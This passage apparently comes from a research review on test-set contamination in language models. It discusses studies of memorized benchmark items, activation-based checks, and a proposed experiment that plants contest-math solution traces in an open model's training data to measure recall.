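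Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's memory of planted items. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Fine-tuning on the MATH training set then improved prediction of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, but worsened it in models that had seen more than 10.

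Two details reduce the apparent conflict between this and Kocyigit and Yildirim's result. Their five copies fall in the range where fine-tuning helped. They also compared contaminated models with clean ones, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. A heavily contaminated model could get worse after fine-tuning and still outperform a clean one.

Activation studies should test for memorization after every stage of training. The finished Qwen3 models could complete fewer problems than their base models, but here the base models showed almost no advantage until further training revealed it.

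### Internal checks on two models with known training

Researchers can also use known training conditions to test whether a method of inspecting activations works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 33-million-parameter model to turn English requests into database queries. They included the schema, which names the table and its columns, in every training example for one copy and in none for the other. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema gives the column name "website" and the table name "backup". Without the schema, a model has to rely on word associations learned in training.

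Habibi and colleagues then applied three checks to 100 pairs of prompts:

1. Changing the column name in the schema must change how strongly the model prefers the correct name.
2. Restoring the original activations at that word, in a single layer, must undo at least 90% of the change.
3. The layer that works most often across all the examples must also work for this one.

The accuracy figures in the table come from testing each model in the form it was trained on:

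| Measure | Trained without schema | Trained with schema |
|---|---|---|
| Correct table and column names | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| Entire query correct | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| Passed all three internal checks | 59% | 76% |

The internal tests showed a difference between the two models that was largely not visible in their accuracy on names. Changing a column name affected the model trained with schemas about three times as strongly as the other model, and most of the schema-trained model's passing examples relied on the first three layers. The effect was spread more widely in the other model.

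But the checks are meant to detect a mechanism for consulting the schema, and a model that had never seen a schema in training passed them 59% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model was trained with schemas by only 76/59, or about 1.3, which would raise a 50% probability to 56%.

Ordinary tests also separated the models better, with a gap of 22 points in the share of entirely correct queries, compared with 17 points on the internal checks. Adding the schema to the prompt lowered the first model's share of entirely correct queries from 72.1% to 10.4%, which would be surprising if the model knew how to use a schema. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating on tasks where the mechanism is known.

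### From short sums to long contest solutions

The addition and relations experiments show that recall can reuse the steps of a computation, but not how often this happens when a reasoning model is given a familiar AIME problem.

The planted answers were wrong, so the models had to suppress the correct sum to give the memorized one, whereas a contaminated model's memory and calculation usually agree. Du and colleagues' models had also learned the rule from tens of thousands of correct examples. A model that can't solve a contest problem may have no correct intermediate values to reuse, and its memory of the solution might work quite differently.

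Schaeffer and colleagues studied something close to that second case. Their models scored near zero on MATH without contamination, and close to 100% with enough copies of the benchmark in their training data. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%. These models could recite memorized text but could barely work out answers. A large reasoning model can do both, which makes its activations hard to interpret.

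Length matters too. To recite a solution word for word, a model must get every token right. If each token has a 99.9% chance, a 400-token solution survives intact 67% of the time, but a 3,600-token trace only about 3% of the time. The real chances change along the text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this formula usually fits the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token at position t:

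> loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

The probability that the model reproduces the entire solution is exp(−sum of the token losses). If E is above zero, every token adds at least E to the sum, so the probability falls exponentially with length. With many copies, E approaches zero. If α is also above 1, later tokens add so little loss that the sum levels off, and the model can reproduce even very long solutions.

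Random sampling makes recitation harder. With 316 copies in training, switching from always choosing the most likely token to ordinary sampling lowered the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. People usually sample from reasoning models, so word-for-word recitation of an entire trace is probably rare. But a model could still recall a final answer or a plan, which takes only a few tokens and can be reworded.

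Differences in the number of copies also make it hard to generalize from these experiments. Du and colleagues trained their addition model for about 600 passes over its training set. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, up to 10 copies made little difference to scores and about 100 raised them to the maximum, but those thresholds may differ in larger models. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how many copies of a MATH-500 problem Qwen2.5 was trained on, or when.

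Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on long traces for a random half of the problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and four other benchmarks, and held out the other half. The score of the 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 rose from 62.8% to 77.8% on AIME 2024 and from 44.4% to 64.6% on AIME 2025. The trained models also became more confident on the held-out problems, which helps explain why most detectors failed. The training therefore seems to have taught them more than the solutions in the traces. But half of an AIME set is only 15 problems, and the held-out half of AIME 2024 may have been in the models' earlier training data.

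### An experiment with planted traces

Closing the gap would require a model that can solve contest problems, long traces planted in publicly searchable data, and matched problems the model has never seen, and much of this already exists.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, released models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in matched versions, with and without planted text. They randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. The items assigned to 0 are ideal controls because they differ from the rest only by chance. The planted material includes book passages, biographies and test questions, but no long mathematical traces. *Apertus* (2025) describes another open model with planted book passages, repeated 1 to 128 times.

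For contest mathematics, the experiment could start from an intermediate version of Olmo 3, since its training data is public:

1. Write 500 new contest problems, each with a second version that has different numbers, and search the Olmo 3 data for anything similar.
2. Assign 100 problems at random to each of five groups, which will appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.
3. Have a teacher model solve every problem by two different valid methods, and choose at random which trace to plant.
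4. Train one model with the planted traces and a twin without them.
5. Run the completion tests, probes and activation swaps on every problem in both models.

The two methods would reveal a remembered plan even when the answer is correct. In the divisibility problem, one trace could subtract 16 from 33. The other could note that each number wanted is 6 times an odd number from 1 to 33, and count 17 of them. If the trained model favors whichever method was in its planted trace, and the twin doesn't, exposure must have caused the preference. The renumbered versions would show whether the model applies the remembered plan to new quantities.

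At 3,600 tokens per trace, the 8,500 planted copies would total about 31 million tokens, only 0.03% of a 100-billion-token training stage. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in one training run, changing 1.8% of its tokens, with little effect on the model's general performance. One of the experiments planted benchmark questions in the training data. Four repetitions raised scores by about 1 point, and 144 raised them by about 19. Their published software works with Olmo 3.

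The timing of the planted traces would need as much care as the number of copies. Wei and colleagues found that models forgot text planted only in the first quarter of training, while text planted in the last quarter was the easiest to extract. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the effect of planted benchmark data faded considerably with further training, even in a 7-billion-parameter model. Experimenters should therefore plant the traces late in training and reserve some copies for fine-tuning, when trace corpora are usually used. Some copies should be paraphrases, since training on these can also raise scores.

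A hundred problems per group would be enough to detect only large effects. If the model solves about half of them, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 2.5 points, so that a 5-point difference equals two standard errors, would take about 800 problems per group.

The main result would be an estimate of how often a given measurement appears when a model is recalling. Researchers need this number to apply Bayes' rule in activation studies, and they now have to guess it. They could measure how often a probe finds the correct intermediate values in heavily planted problems where the model follows the planted method, and compare this with the probe's rate on unseen problems that the model solves. Comparing the two models layer by layer would also help with a question raised in *From Representation to Readout* (2026), whether training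 mainly changes the information in the activations or how the model reads it out.
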